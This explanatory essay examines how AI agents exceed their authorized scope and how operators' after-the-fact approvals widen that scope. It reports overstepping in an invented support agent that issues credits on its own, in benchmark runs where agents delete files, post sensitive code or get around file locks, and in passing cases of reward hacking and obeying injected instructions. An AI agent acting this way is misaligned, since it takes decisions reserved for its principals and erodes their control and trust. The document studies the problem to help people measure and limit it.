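# Approving unplanned AI agent behavior after the fact, and how accepted scope widens

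## Useful actions nobody asked for, and the choice they give an operator

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command shell, a browser or an email account, whereas a chatbot only answers. Agents sometimes do useful things that nobody asked for, and their operators must then forbid the behavior, tolerate it or make it part of the agent's job. Operators often decide only after the agent has acted. If they then accept the action, that is after-the-fact approval. Each approval tends to be small and sensible, but how a long run of them affects the written description of what the agent is for is an open question.

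### Agents, harnesses and operators

Unlike an ordinary program, an agent works without scripted steps. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the example of receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, chooses an expense category and submits the claim through the employer's system. The system then flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before it tries again. It keeps planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person.

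The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and decides when it must ask permission. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes the harness from the environment, which is the files, browsers and databases the agent works on. The model proposes an action, and the harness allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. How often a person is consulted therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. In tests with vague instructions reported in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the model Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness and 10.5% of runs in another harness, OpenCode.

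A permission prompt is a message the harness shows when it pauses the agent to ask for approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the prompt shows the command about to run with a short description, and the user can answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again. Such prompts are becoming less common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have, since August 14, sent actions to an automated check by default instead of prompting a person. As a result, people probably do more of their judging afterwards, when they read through what the agent did.

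The operator is the person or organization that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it may do, though usage varies. Anthropic uses the word for those who build on its programming interface, not for end users. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, refers to a "system deployer" and a user. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the party that grants authority from the human who monitors or approves on that party's behalf. This distinction matters in practice because the employee who clicks "approve" may have no power to rewrite the agent's instructions and may not know who does.

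### Why instructions never list every allowed action

An agent's scope is the set of actions it has authority to take, whether its instructions state them or fairly imply them. Conventional software can define that set exactly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that role-based access control makes a binary distinction between what an account may and may not do. But agents get much of their authority from ordinary sentences, which are ambiguous and depend on context.

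Some of the gap comes from saving effort. Shavit and colleagues remark that users almost always state their preferences incompletely, because nobody wants to "tell their life story just to get help baking a cake". But the gap also makes an agent worth having, since an operator who could list every action in advance could write a script instead. Liu calls that arrangement a workflow, in which code fixes the sequence of steps and the model fills in certain slots. A harness fixes only the conditions under which the model picks its own sequence, so anyone who chooses an agent over a workflow has chosen to leave the steps open.

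Steps that a request leaves open still have limits. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, offers a workable distinction between filling in a detail the request left blank and performing a new operation the user never authorized. If a user wants a hotel's address added to tomorrow's calendar event, an agent that looks up the address in the booking confirmation is filling in a detail. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, forwarding it would be a new operation. Those two cases are clear enough, but plenty of ordinary work falls somewhere between them.

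An out-of-scope action is one the agent can take but has no authority to take, whatever the result. Zhang and colleagues, who found such actions in 19.2% of their test runs, begin with a harmless example. Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest what she could archive or delete. It returns a list, but it has also archived some threads and deleted a few messages without asking. She checks at once and finds that the archived threads were low-priority and the deleted emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing. The actions were still out of scope because she had asked only for suggestions.

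There are few public records of this kind of welcome overreach. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, assembled 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. But the databases collect cases of harm or controversy, and Wang and colleagues also excluded every record in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, so cases where an agent tidied something up and was thanked for it are left out.

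### An invented example: the support agent

In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent has two instructions, to answer customers' billing questions and to draft refunds for a person to approve. For this work it has accounts in the ticket and billing systems, and both accounts allow it to do far more than its instructions mention.

In the third week, the agent starts merging duplicate tickets. Customers who wrote twice about one charge used to get two answers, sometimes different ones. The shift supervisor notices that merging saves time and approves it.

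A month later, the agent is closing tickets that it judges resolved, for example after a customer writes back "thanks, got it". The supervisor approves that too. Merging two tickets already closes one of them, so closing a ticket looks familiar.

Then the agent starts issuing small credits on its own, four or five dollars for an obvious double charge, without drafting them first or waiting for approval. The supervisor checks a few, finds them correct and lets them stand, since the agent has always handled refunds and a small credit settles a ticket it would have closed anyway.

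Each of these habits is an unplanned behavior, a recurring way of acting that the operator neither specified nor foresaw. The sentence about a person approving refunds is still in the instructions, unchanged. The supervisor would have said no if someone had asked in the first week whether the agent should pay out money by itself.

### Four answers and what they leave on record

The supervisor, or whoever in the company has the authority, could have responded to each new habit in four ways. The responses differ most in what they leave in the scope record, meaning any document, prompt, rule file or log that states what the agent is meant to do.

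| Choice | Applied to the merged tickets | What a newcomer finds a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the behavior | Write "do not merge tickets" into the instructions, or remove the merge function | A stated limit, perhaps with a reason |
| Tolerate it silently | Notice and do nothing | Merged tickets in the activity log, and no sign that anyone judged them |
| Accept one instance | Approve Tuesday's merge | At most a note about Tuesday, beside the old instructions |
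| Change the scope | Add merging to the instructions, with its limits | Text that gives the agent this task and marks where it stops |

Silence takes the least effort but is the hardest response to interpret later, because a log looks the same whether the operator liked the behavior or nobody noticed it. An operator can accept a single instance carefully, for example with an engineering waiver, which records the acceptance of a particular departure from a requirement while the requirement stays in force. A "fine, thanks" in a chat window is much less precise, because the supervisor hasn't identified the requirement or said when the acceptance ends.

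In working software, one answer can approve both the current action and similar ones later. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a plain yes to a permission prompt runs the command once and saves no rule. For a shell command, "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves an allow-rule, which lets the agent run that kind of command without asking in later sessions on the same code repository. Users can attach a comment to a single yes or no, but not to the answer that creates the standing rule. The rule itself contains a command pattern and no record of what the command was for.

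According to the same documentation, Claude Code enforces permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do. An operator can therefore widen an agent's permissions without changing the document that describes its job, and rewriting that document does not revoke any permissions.

People seem inclined to put off decisions about scope even when they can make them in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a simulated workday with 113 people who had no professional software background. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. During the day, 148 actions that went beyond the task got through in that group, and participants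 had approved 133 of them on the spot. The money and messages were pretend, so participants may have been more relaxed than they would be at work.

Some operators do decide explicitly what an agent may do without asking. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes a production release during which Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time whether it could read the cloud logs. The developer changed the configuration so that routine work no longer needed approval. This widened the agent's permissions considerably, but the developer chose to do it and could explain why.

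### The erosion argument

The support agent's case follows a general pattern. The argument that routine approval erodes an agent's scope has five premises.

1. The written scope is incomplete, and approving an instance often leaves it unchanged. The two sentences do not mention merging, before or after the supervisor approves it.
2. Each approved instance becomes the baseline for the next, the baseline being the state against which people judge a new departure. The supervisor compares closing with merging, and credits with closing. Nobody compares credits with the two sentences.
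3. Approval rests on the good result. The credits were correct, and that was the reason for letting them stand.
4. Frequent approvals get little examination. The fortieth merged ticket receives a glance, if that.
5. Agents treat acceptance as permission. An agent whose merge drew thanks, or no objection, keeps merging and moves on to neighboring actions.

The conclusion is that the agent's scope grows beyond what the operator would have approved at the start, without anyone having decided so.

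The shifting baseline has the longest history of the five. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance", from her study of the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, to describe how people come to see repeated departures from a standard as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies, where each generation of systems released without catastrophe widens the implicit safety baseline for the next. People can also quickly forget earlier baselines. In an interview on Simon Willison's weblog in July 2026, Thariq, an engineer at Anthropic, said of Claude Code's permission prompts, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow." That is one person's remark about a product's default setting, so it illustrates the premise but is weak evidence for it.

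Agents can also exceed their authority faster than through erosion, and without any approvals. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, study how this happens within a single task, with no attacker involved. In their opening example, an agent with a follow-up email to draft queries private customer history and then searches a manager's mailbox because the extra material looks useful. The erosion argument concerns a process that takes weeks instead of minutes, and that a person could stop at every step but doesn't. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, attributes the difficulty to people approving single operations while consequences build up in the overall outcome. An approval record might therefore hold "forty-seven green lights" without showing their combined result.

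The argument depends on some premises more than others. If the supervisor had added a line to the instructions each time, the scope would have grown just as far, but the supervisor would have decided on each expansion, and the last clause of the conclusion would be false. The agent gets from merging tickets to paying out money because the baseline shifts. A reviewer who compared every new habit with the original two sentences might well have approved the merging but would have stopped at the credits. The agent's response to approval looks least necessary, since a behavior can recur without encouragement, though erosion would be faster if agents do take acceptance as permission. The argument also depends heavily on the words "often" and "little". If approvals rarely leave the instructions out of date, a yearly review would catch the difference.

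The rival view is that nobody can write a good specification before watching the agent work, and that what people keep approving is the best evidence of what they wanted. On this view, merging duplicates belonged in the support agent's job from the first day, and the company found that out by approving the merges.

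## When an AI agent's action is outside its scope

The erosion argument and its rival lead to opposite conclusions from the support agent's small credits, but both depend on being able to tell whether paying them was part of the agent's job. The good result doesn't show whether it was, and neither does the fact that the billing system accepted the payments.

### Ability, permission and authority

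An agent's abilities depend on its tools and accounts, its permissions depend on its harness, and its authority comes from its principal, the person or organization it acts for. The support agent was able to issue credits because its billing account included that function and nothing in its harness blocked it. But it had no authority to do so, because it had been instructed to draft refunds for a person to approve.

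Permission and authority can differ in working products too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can edit files inside the project folder without any check, since the user can review and undo the edits later. Shell commands and other riskier actions go to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the user authorized the action. The classifier does not count an action as authorized merely because it relates to the user's goal, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. So if a user asks that question and the agent answers by rewriting a source file in the project folder, the harness permits the edit even though, by Anthropic's own standard, the user did not authorize it. The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, since the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees.

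An agent's authority can be read narrowly or broadly. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the user's literal words require, what the user would actually want, and what the deploying organization's policy allows. If someone tells a banking agent to "check my balance", one balance lookup satisfies the literal request. Some customers would also like to see recent transactions, and the bank's privacy rules might forbid fetching card details even if the customer wanted them. Scope, meaning what the instructions state or fairly imply, is wider than the literal words but can be narrower than the user's wishes. The shift supervisor's approval of the merged tickets therefore doesn't by itself show that the instructions implied merging them.

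### Initiative, mistakes, gaming and planted instructions

An agent can leave its scope for different reasons. It may understand the goal and try to help, but go further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior. The agent may also make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared database for a test copy. In a prompt injection, it obeys instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page. A misaligned model would be pursuing a goal of its own.

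Incompetence and reward hacking can look similar to acting outside scope. An incompetent agent fails at the task, whereas an overeager one often finishes it and then does something extra. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. An agent that rewrites a failing test to make it pass may leave the work undone while editing only files it was allowed to change.

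Some real cases fit more than one category. In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent acted on its own initiative and may also have made a mistake. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection and reward hacking as separate subjects, but its 24 categories of overeager behavior include obeying injected instructions and gaming tests.

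The cause of an action doesn't change whether it was authorized. A refund that the support agent pays because of a hidden command in a customer's email is as far outside its scope as one it pays on its own initiative. But the cause matters a great deal to an operator deciding whether to approve the action afterwards. Approving something the agent did on its own initiative may reveal something about what the operator wants, while approving a lucky mistake reveals very little. If a hidden command caused the action, approving it endorses a stranger's instruction.

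### Two formal definitions

Zhang and colleagues define scope one case at a time, with what they call an authorization contract. It has three parts, written (I, C, O):

- I is the instruction, in the principal's own words.
- C is a list of completion criteria. A run completes the task if it meets at least one of them.
- O is a list of out-of-authorization actions. A run is out of authorization if the agent performs at least one of them.

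A judge applies the two lists separately, so an agent can succeed or fail at the task whether or not it exceeds its authority. The out-of-authorization rate is the share of runs in which the agent did anything on list O.

Qu and colleagues define a single overeager operation, op, with a formula:

Overeager(op) ≡ op ∉ A ∧ (ΔΣ_write ≠ ∅ ∨ ΔΣ_read ∩ R_sensitive ≠ ∅)

A is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. Σ is the state of the environment, including its files, running processes and network connections. ΔΣ_write is what the operation changes, ΔΣ_read is what it reads, and R_sensitive is a predefined list of sensitive places, such as stored login keys and command history. An operation is overeager if the prompt doesn't authorize it and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. An agent that considers deleting a file but doesn't is not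 overeager, and neither is one that opens an irrelevant document that isn't sensitive.

Both definitions require a person to decide what goes into O or A, which is the hard part. The formula looks more general because anything missing from A could count. But in their experiments, Qu and colleagues score each run with traps, which are prewritten checks that fire when the agent takes a specific forbidden action. So in practice both teams count only the overstepping that somebody anticipated, a limit that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. This is a problem for unplanned behavior, which the operator by definition did not foresee. In the first week, nobody at the support company would have thought to put "merges duplicate tickets" on a list of forbidden actions.

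### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents exceed their authority. They took 44 real cases from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers, and turned each into a task for an agent in a simulated environment. They then changed the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation to make 242 more, for a total of 286 tasks in ten domains, from travel to health care.

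Every task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep, such as a vague instruction or a shortcut that takes fewer steps than the proper route. The environment leaves both routes open, so the agent can always finish without exceeding its authority. A simulated principal answers the agent's messages and refuses any out-of-scope proposal, but does not volunteer information.

Zhang and colleagues ran each task once in 24 configurations, combining four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's agent kit. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high) because it lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it for Claude Sonnet 5. A person checked 100 of the automated verdicts on authorization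 and agreed with 97.

Completing a task did not mean that an agent had stayed in scope. Of the 6,327 completed runs, 19.1% contained an out-of-authorization action, and completion rate did not correlate with out-of-authorization rate across the 24 configurations. In their own benchmark, Cao and colleagues found that more capable models went out of scope more often, with the most capable doing so at rates of 43% to 61%. The two results seem to differ but may be compatible, because three of the four models in AuthorizationBench completed about 95% of their tasks, so completion rates there hardly separate strong models from weak ones.

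The risk of direct harm made little difference either. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the out-of-scope action directly harmed safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it did and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). In another 87 pairs, ordinary pressures led agents out of scope more often than malicious injections did (23.5% versus 17.6%), so defenses against attackers alone would miss much of the problem.

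Agents that consulted their principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% of runs for agents that didn't. The gap remained after adjustment for model, harness, effort and domain, but it doesn't prove that asking keeps agents in bounds, because agents may ask more often when the boundary is easy to see. The simulated principal also correctly refuses every out-of-scope request, something a busy supervisor would not do.

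In 313 of the runs that went out of scope, the agent contacted its principal at some point, but in 68.4% of those it did so only after the first out-of-scope action. By then the principal, like the support agent's supervisor, could object to the action or accept it, but could no longer prevent it.

### Benchmarks of overeager coding agents

Qu and colleagues tested coding agents on 500 ordinary requests, in about 7,500 runs. In their opening example, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup holding the only copy of the company's production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, which would have passed a test that checked only whether the trash was gone.

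They also tested how much it matters to tell the agent where its authority ends. For a smaller set of 76 scenarios, they wrote two versions of each prompt, identical except that one stated the scope of the user's consent. They then ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager runs, consent stated | Overeager runs, statement removed |
|---|---|---|
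| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% is the most striking of the three, but it comes from Claude Code running another company's model, GLM-4.6, on a hand-picked pilot set in which only the consent statement varied. In the full set of 500, where Qu and colleagues also varied the prompt style, the number of files and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points and was not statistically significant. They treat the pilot figure as an upper bound.

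Later work supports the basic finding. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports on 128 requests given to each of three products. At first, 13 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes in Claude Code, 54 in Codex and 24 in Qwen Code. After the researchers added a statement of scope to each request, none did. The share of Codex tasks that ended in the correct final state also rose from 34% to 99%. A loose statement of scope helps much less. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave agents a list of permitted tools that was longer than the task needed, the agents made extra calls roughly in proportion to the excess.

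The harness affected the rate of overeager behavior even more than the statement of consent did. The rate ranged from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and from 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

A follow-up by an overlapping team complicates the conclusion that a harness that asks keeps agents in scope. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded overeager behavior in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, and OpenHands had the highest average of the four harnesses, at 36.16%. Unlike the earlier study, SNARE directs more runs toward the kinds of scenario that have already produced overeager behavior, and it counts any file added or removed without a request, including changes the user might have welcomed. Some of the models were also different versions. The harness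 still explained more of the variation than the model did, so the choice of harness seems to matter, but an operator can't determine from these two studies which one is safest.

### Temptation and everyday use

The researchers built these tasks to tempt agents into overstepping, so none of the figures measures how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The SNARE team says so directly and calls its results elicitation rates. Zhang and colleagues are less careful. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them, but this holds only for users whose tasks resemble those in the study, which are based on publicly reported failures and always include some pressure. Their runs also lasted about five minutes at most, so they couldn't capture habits that build up over weeks.

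Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested agents in conditions closer to normal use. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model play the user from there, steering toward a situation where the agent might overstep. They tested three such situations on three models. The model that played the user also scored the agent's conduct from 1 to 10, and gave about seven in ten continuations a 1, the least concerning score.

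The average combines situations with very different rates. When the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, agents edited, created or deleted files in 6 to 31 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. In one session, the user asked how feasible a change would be, and the agent replied that it was fully feasible and already in place. When the task required editing a file that someone had locked, agents tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions.

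A lock can be a deliberate safeguard or a misconfigured setting, so getting around one isn't clearly overstepping. Lim and Neo therefore added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Two of the three models then stopped getting around locks entirely, which suggests that they had been treating the lock as a fault to repair. The third, Kimi K3, still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions.

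Even these figures come from sessions that the researchers steered toward problem behavior. The figures show that agents readily overstep in realistic conversations and that how often they do depends heavily on the situation, but an operator who wants a base rate would have to measure it in their own logs.

### Three hard cases

The definitions are easiest to apply when the instruction reserves a decision for the user. Emily asked her agent for suggestions, and it deleted emails, though only promotional ones. The deletions belong on list O of her contract, and they also satisfy the formula because they changed the mailbox without authority. It doesn't matter that she could easily spare the emails. If she had asked the agent to clean up her inbox, the same deletions would probably have been in scope. But a vague verb doesn't authorize every action it could describe. In one case from Anthropic's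 log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies.

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a developer asks an agent to find the cause of a compilation error and to consult an online forum. The agent posts a reply there through the developer's account, including some sensitive code, and then completes the task with the right fix. The reply is out of authorization because permission to consult a forum doesn't include permission to post on it in someone else's name. That would be true even if the code had been harmless. The formula fits this case less well, since the lasting change is on someone else's server, and Qu and colleagues say their own logging can miss writes to remote services.

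The most difficult case is a small, useful addition to the requested work. Suppose an agent fixing one bug notices another in the next function and fixes that too. Under either definition, someone must first decide whether the request implied the second fix, and people disagree about that. Lim and Neo had a person check some of their automated verdicts on sessions where the user only asked questions. In three of ten cases, the person disagreed with the automated judge's finding of overstepping because the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo kept the strict rule that any edit counts as overstepping.

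Some developers of coding agents grade such extras by degree. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, includes a rubric that gives 4 points for a minimal change, 3 for "minor harmless cleanup", and fewer as the unrelated changes grow. That fits how programmers tend to react, but it requires knowing which cleanups are harmless. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case where nobody knew in time whether the extra changes were harmless. The task was to add one option to an astronomy library. One version of the agent did this with a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. A second version debated its plan with a reviewer and a critic. Its 32-line patch also removed an existing setting and added a function for a situation the reviewer had imagined, and it failed the tests.

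*MobileGrail* distinguishes filling in a detail from performing a new operation, which gives a reasonable answer for the neighboring bug. If the requested fix won't work without the second repair, the second repair is a detail of that fix. If the two are independent, the second repair is a new operation, and the agent can report the bug and leave it alone. An agent that repairs it anyway has overstepped, but only slightly, and the user can see the change and undo it.

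### Whether harmless overstepping is a failure

It is fair to ask why an out-of-scope action should count as a failure if it does no harm. Instructions are always incomplete, so any boundary around them is partly a guess at what the principal would have said. If Emily had been happy to see the promotions go, asking her about them would have interrupted her and protected nothing. A strict rule also discourages the initiative that makes an agent useful. A principal who dislikes the result can still say so afterwards, when the facts are known. On this view, only actions that hurt somebody or that the principal regrets should count as failures.

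That argument relies on principals wanting most of the extras. Zhang, Wan and colleagues had people judge 340 tool calls that went beyond what a request strictly needed. Participants rated 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. Even for vague requests, which leave the most room for a helpful guess, 63.9% were unwanted. But all of these calls retrieved private data, which people may guard more closely than a ticket queue, so a smaller share of other kinds of extra work might be unwanted.

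Zhang and colleagues give a more basic reply, which applies even when the principal is pleased. Emily asked for suggestions because she meant to choose which messages to delete. The agent took that choice from her by deleting them, even if she would have chosen the same ones. They argue that this weakens her control over the agent and her trust in it, and that in professional work she may have to answer for what it did. Their argument draws on agency law, where acting within the authority granted is a basic duty, and they did not measure trust or control in real users.

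The reply is strongest where the principal has clearly reserved a decision for itself. The support company wrote that a person approves refunds, so an agent that pays one, whatever the amount, has overridden a choice the company had already made. The company had made no such choice about merging tickets, because nobody had thought about it. Calling the refunds and the merges the same kind of failure therefore seems too strict.

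Harmless cases also matter for a practical reason, apart from the principle. A run of harmless extras is weak evidence of good judgment, so an operator who sees an agent delete a few promotions can't assume that it would have left an important message alone. In the 91 matched pairs in AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped almost as often when the action would do direct harm as when it was harmless. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash was significantly more restrained when harm was at stake, and it still overstepped in 17.9% of those runs, against 24.4% of the harmless ones.

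## Where an agent's intended scope is written down

An operator can compare a new behavior with the agent's job only if some record describes the job. The support company's record is two sentences long. The first premise of the erosion argument is that such records are incomplete and that operators often approve an action without updating the records. Most operators have several kinds of scope record, so the premise needs to be checked against each kind.

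The same test works for all of them. Suppose a reviewer joins the support company a year later and finds thousands of merged tickets. She should be able to tell from the record alone whether the company intended the merging, tolerated it or never considered it.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can change it | Does it keep old versions? | Does it give a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company that builds the application | Its developers | Only under version control | If the author adds one |
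| Project instruction file | The project's developers | Anyone who can commit to the project | Yes, if committed | If the author adds one |
| Tool and credential grants | Administrators of each connected system | The same administrators | Depends on the system | Usually elsewhere, for example in an access request |
| Allow-rule | A developer, or the harness after a click | The developer or an administrator | Only in shared, committed files | Seldom |
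| Behavior specification or usage policy | The model's developer | The model's developer | Often, as dated editions | Specifications often do |
| System card | The agent's or model's developer | The same developer | Usually one card per release | It mostly reports tests |
| Internal register | Someone the operator appoints | The same person | Depends on the operator | Depends on the form |
| Activity log | The harness | Ideally nobody | It only grows | No |

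### Prompts and instruction files

The system prompt is standing text that a model receives before any request. Shavit and colleagues assign it to the system deployer, while the user supplies the goal for each session. An operator who buys a finished agent may be unable to read the whole prompt. For example, Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's system prompt. Users can add standing instructions by appending text to that prompt or writing a file called CLAUDE.md.

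Project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and the similar open-format AGENTS.md, are kept with a project's code and guide the coding agents that work on it. *Agent READMEs* (2025) counted 922 CLAUDE.md files, 694 AGENTS.md files and 687 instruction files for GitHub Copilot in 1,925 open-source repositories. The repositories with a CLAUDE.md were on average 995 days old when they adopted an instruction file, so their developers were presumably writing rules for work already under way.

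These files do best on the reviewer's test, because version control keeps each earlier wording with its author and date. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, lists the commit it used for each one, so anyone can recover the same text. If the support company kept its instructions this way and had added a line about merging, the reviewer would know that somebody intended the merging, and since when. Without such a line, she couldn't tell whether the company had tolerated the merging or failed to notice it.

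She might also have to look in several places. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025) collected CLAUDE.md files from popular projects and found 45 that only pointed to other files. All three studies cover public software projects, and private companies may maintain their instructions better or worse.

### Permissions as evidence of intent

The reviewer might next check what the agent's accounts allow, since somebody chose to grant them. The support agent's ticket account allows merging, but that is weak evidence that anyone wanted the agent to merge tickets. Agents usually reach resources through access controls designed for employees and services, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out, and permissions broad enough for every task will often be too broad for any single one. The flexibility that makes agents useful also tempts developers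 to give them many tools and broad credentials at the start, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

The same paper distinguishes several levels at which an operator could set limits, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, and the recipient or amount in the call. An ordinary account covers the first level in a good deal of detail but covers the others much less, and the support company's rule on refunds depends on those others.

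Credentials can even contradict the instructions. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes how an agent on the Replit platform erased a live database in July 2025, during a project by the company SaaStr. The user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code, but a single credential gave it access to both the development and production systems. Someone who saw only the credentials might have concluded that the agent was supposed to change production data.

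Allow-rules seem more informative, because each one shows that somebody approved something. Claude Code reads them from four settings files. An organization's administrators control one, a team can share another through version control, and the other two are personal, one for all of a user's projects and one for a single project. When a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command, Claude Code saves the rule in the personal file for that project, which stays out of version control by default. Claude Code combines the rules from all four files, so a teammate who reads the shared file sees only part of what a colleague's agent is allowed to do.

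Claude Code users can list every active rule along with the file it came from, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. But the rules don't include reasons, and the settings format doesn't allow comments where developers could add them. A rule that a developer wrote after some thought therefore looks the same as one that a user created with a click. One click can also create up to five rules, because when a user permanently approves a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval.

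Even the person who gave the approvals may lose track of them. In *Learning in public cleaning up Claude Code settings*, Nadel asked Claude to review his own list because he was "almost certain" he had been too permissive. He suspected it contained redundant entries and possibly dangerous ones. Nadel is one developer, but the reviewer would be reading the same kind of file and would know less about it than he did.

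For the merged tickets, an allow-rule would be better evidence than someone's account. It would show that merging had been considered, but only in the sense that somebody once saw a merge command and approved it. It wouldn't show whether that person thought merging was part of the agent's job.

### What the model's developer publishes

A behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how a developer wants its models to act in general. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. Neither would mention a particular company's tickets. They matter to the reviewer mainly because they describe how the model should treat an operator's instructions, so she still has to go back to the two sentences.

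A system card is a developer's report on a model or product, including how it behaved in tests. A developer might note in the card that an agent tends to tidy up more than users ask. The support company could then expect something like merging, but the card couldn't show whether the company would want it.

The operator's own register, a list of the agents an organization runs, is more promising. Ideally it includes a purpose and a responsible person for each agent. The support agent's entry would probably be too short to cover merging, but if it listed the head of support as the owner, the reviewer would at least know whom to ask.

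### How a log becomes a rule

Some of these records, such as instructions, usage policies and permission rules, are prescriptive, meaning they state what the agent should do. Descriptive records, such as activity logs and the test results in a system card, state what somebody saw the agent do. The support agent's log records many merges, but it doesn't state that the agent should make them.

Software can turn a record of what programs tried to do into rules for what they may do, and system administrators have used a tool for this for many years. SELinux is a security system for Linux that blocks any access its policy doesn't allow. It gives every process and file a label called a type, and the policy lists what each type of process may do to each type of file. The *audit2allow* utility reads the log of blocked attempts and writes rules that would have allowed them.

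Red Hat's *Allowing Access* demonstrates the steps with a program called certwatch:

1. SELinux stops certwatch from writing to a directory named "cache" and logs the attempt. The entry includes the time, the program, the directory's name and both types, `certwatch_t` for the program and `var_t` for the directory.
2. The administrator asks the tool why this happened. It answers that an allow rule is missing.
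3. The tool prints the missing rule, `allow certwatch_t var_t:dir write;`.
4. The administrator packages the rule as a module and installs it. From then on, certwatch may write to the directory.

Certwatch tried to write to one directory, but the new rule covers every directory of the same type. Red Hat warns that such modules may allow more access than necessary and recommends posting them to a mailing list for review. The rule also doesn't include the date or the directory's name, so a later reader can't tell what prompted it. The explanation in step 2 is nearly circular, because SELinux blocks whatever no rule allows. "A rule is missing" only means that the access was blocked, and doesn't show that certwatch should have it.

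Whether the policy should allow a blocked action depends on why the program attempted it. According to Red Hat's *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux*, a block is usually a sign of misconfiguration. For example, an administrator may have put a website in an unusual directory without relabeling it. The right fix is a new label, whereas a generated rule could give the web server access to every file of the old type. Sometimes the policy really is out of date, as when a new version of a database does something legitimate that the policy doesn't yet allow. A request for major privileges could also mean that an attacker has taken over the program. Given log entries from all three cases, audit2allow produces three rules in the same format.

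The audit2allow tool generates SELinux rules from logs of denied operations. Its manual tells administrators to take care that these rules don't create a security threat, and warns against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes". Red Hat now says that audit2allow should not be the first option. Approving an agent's actions from a log is similarly difficult, because the entry for a useful action the agent took on its own initiative may look just like the entry for a lucky mistake or for obedience to a prompt injection.

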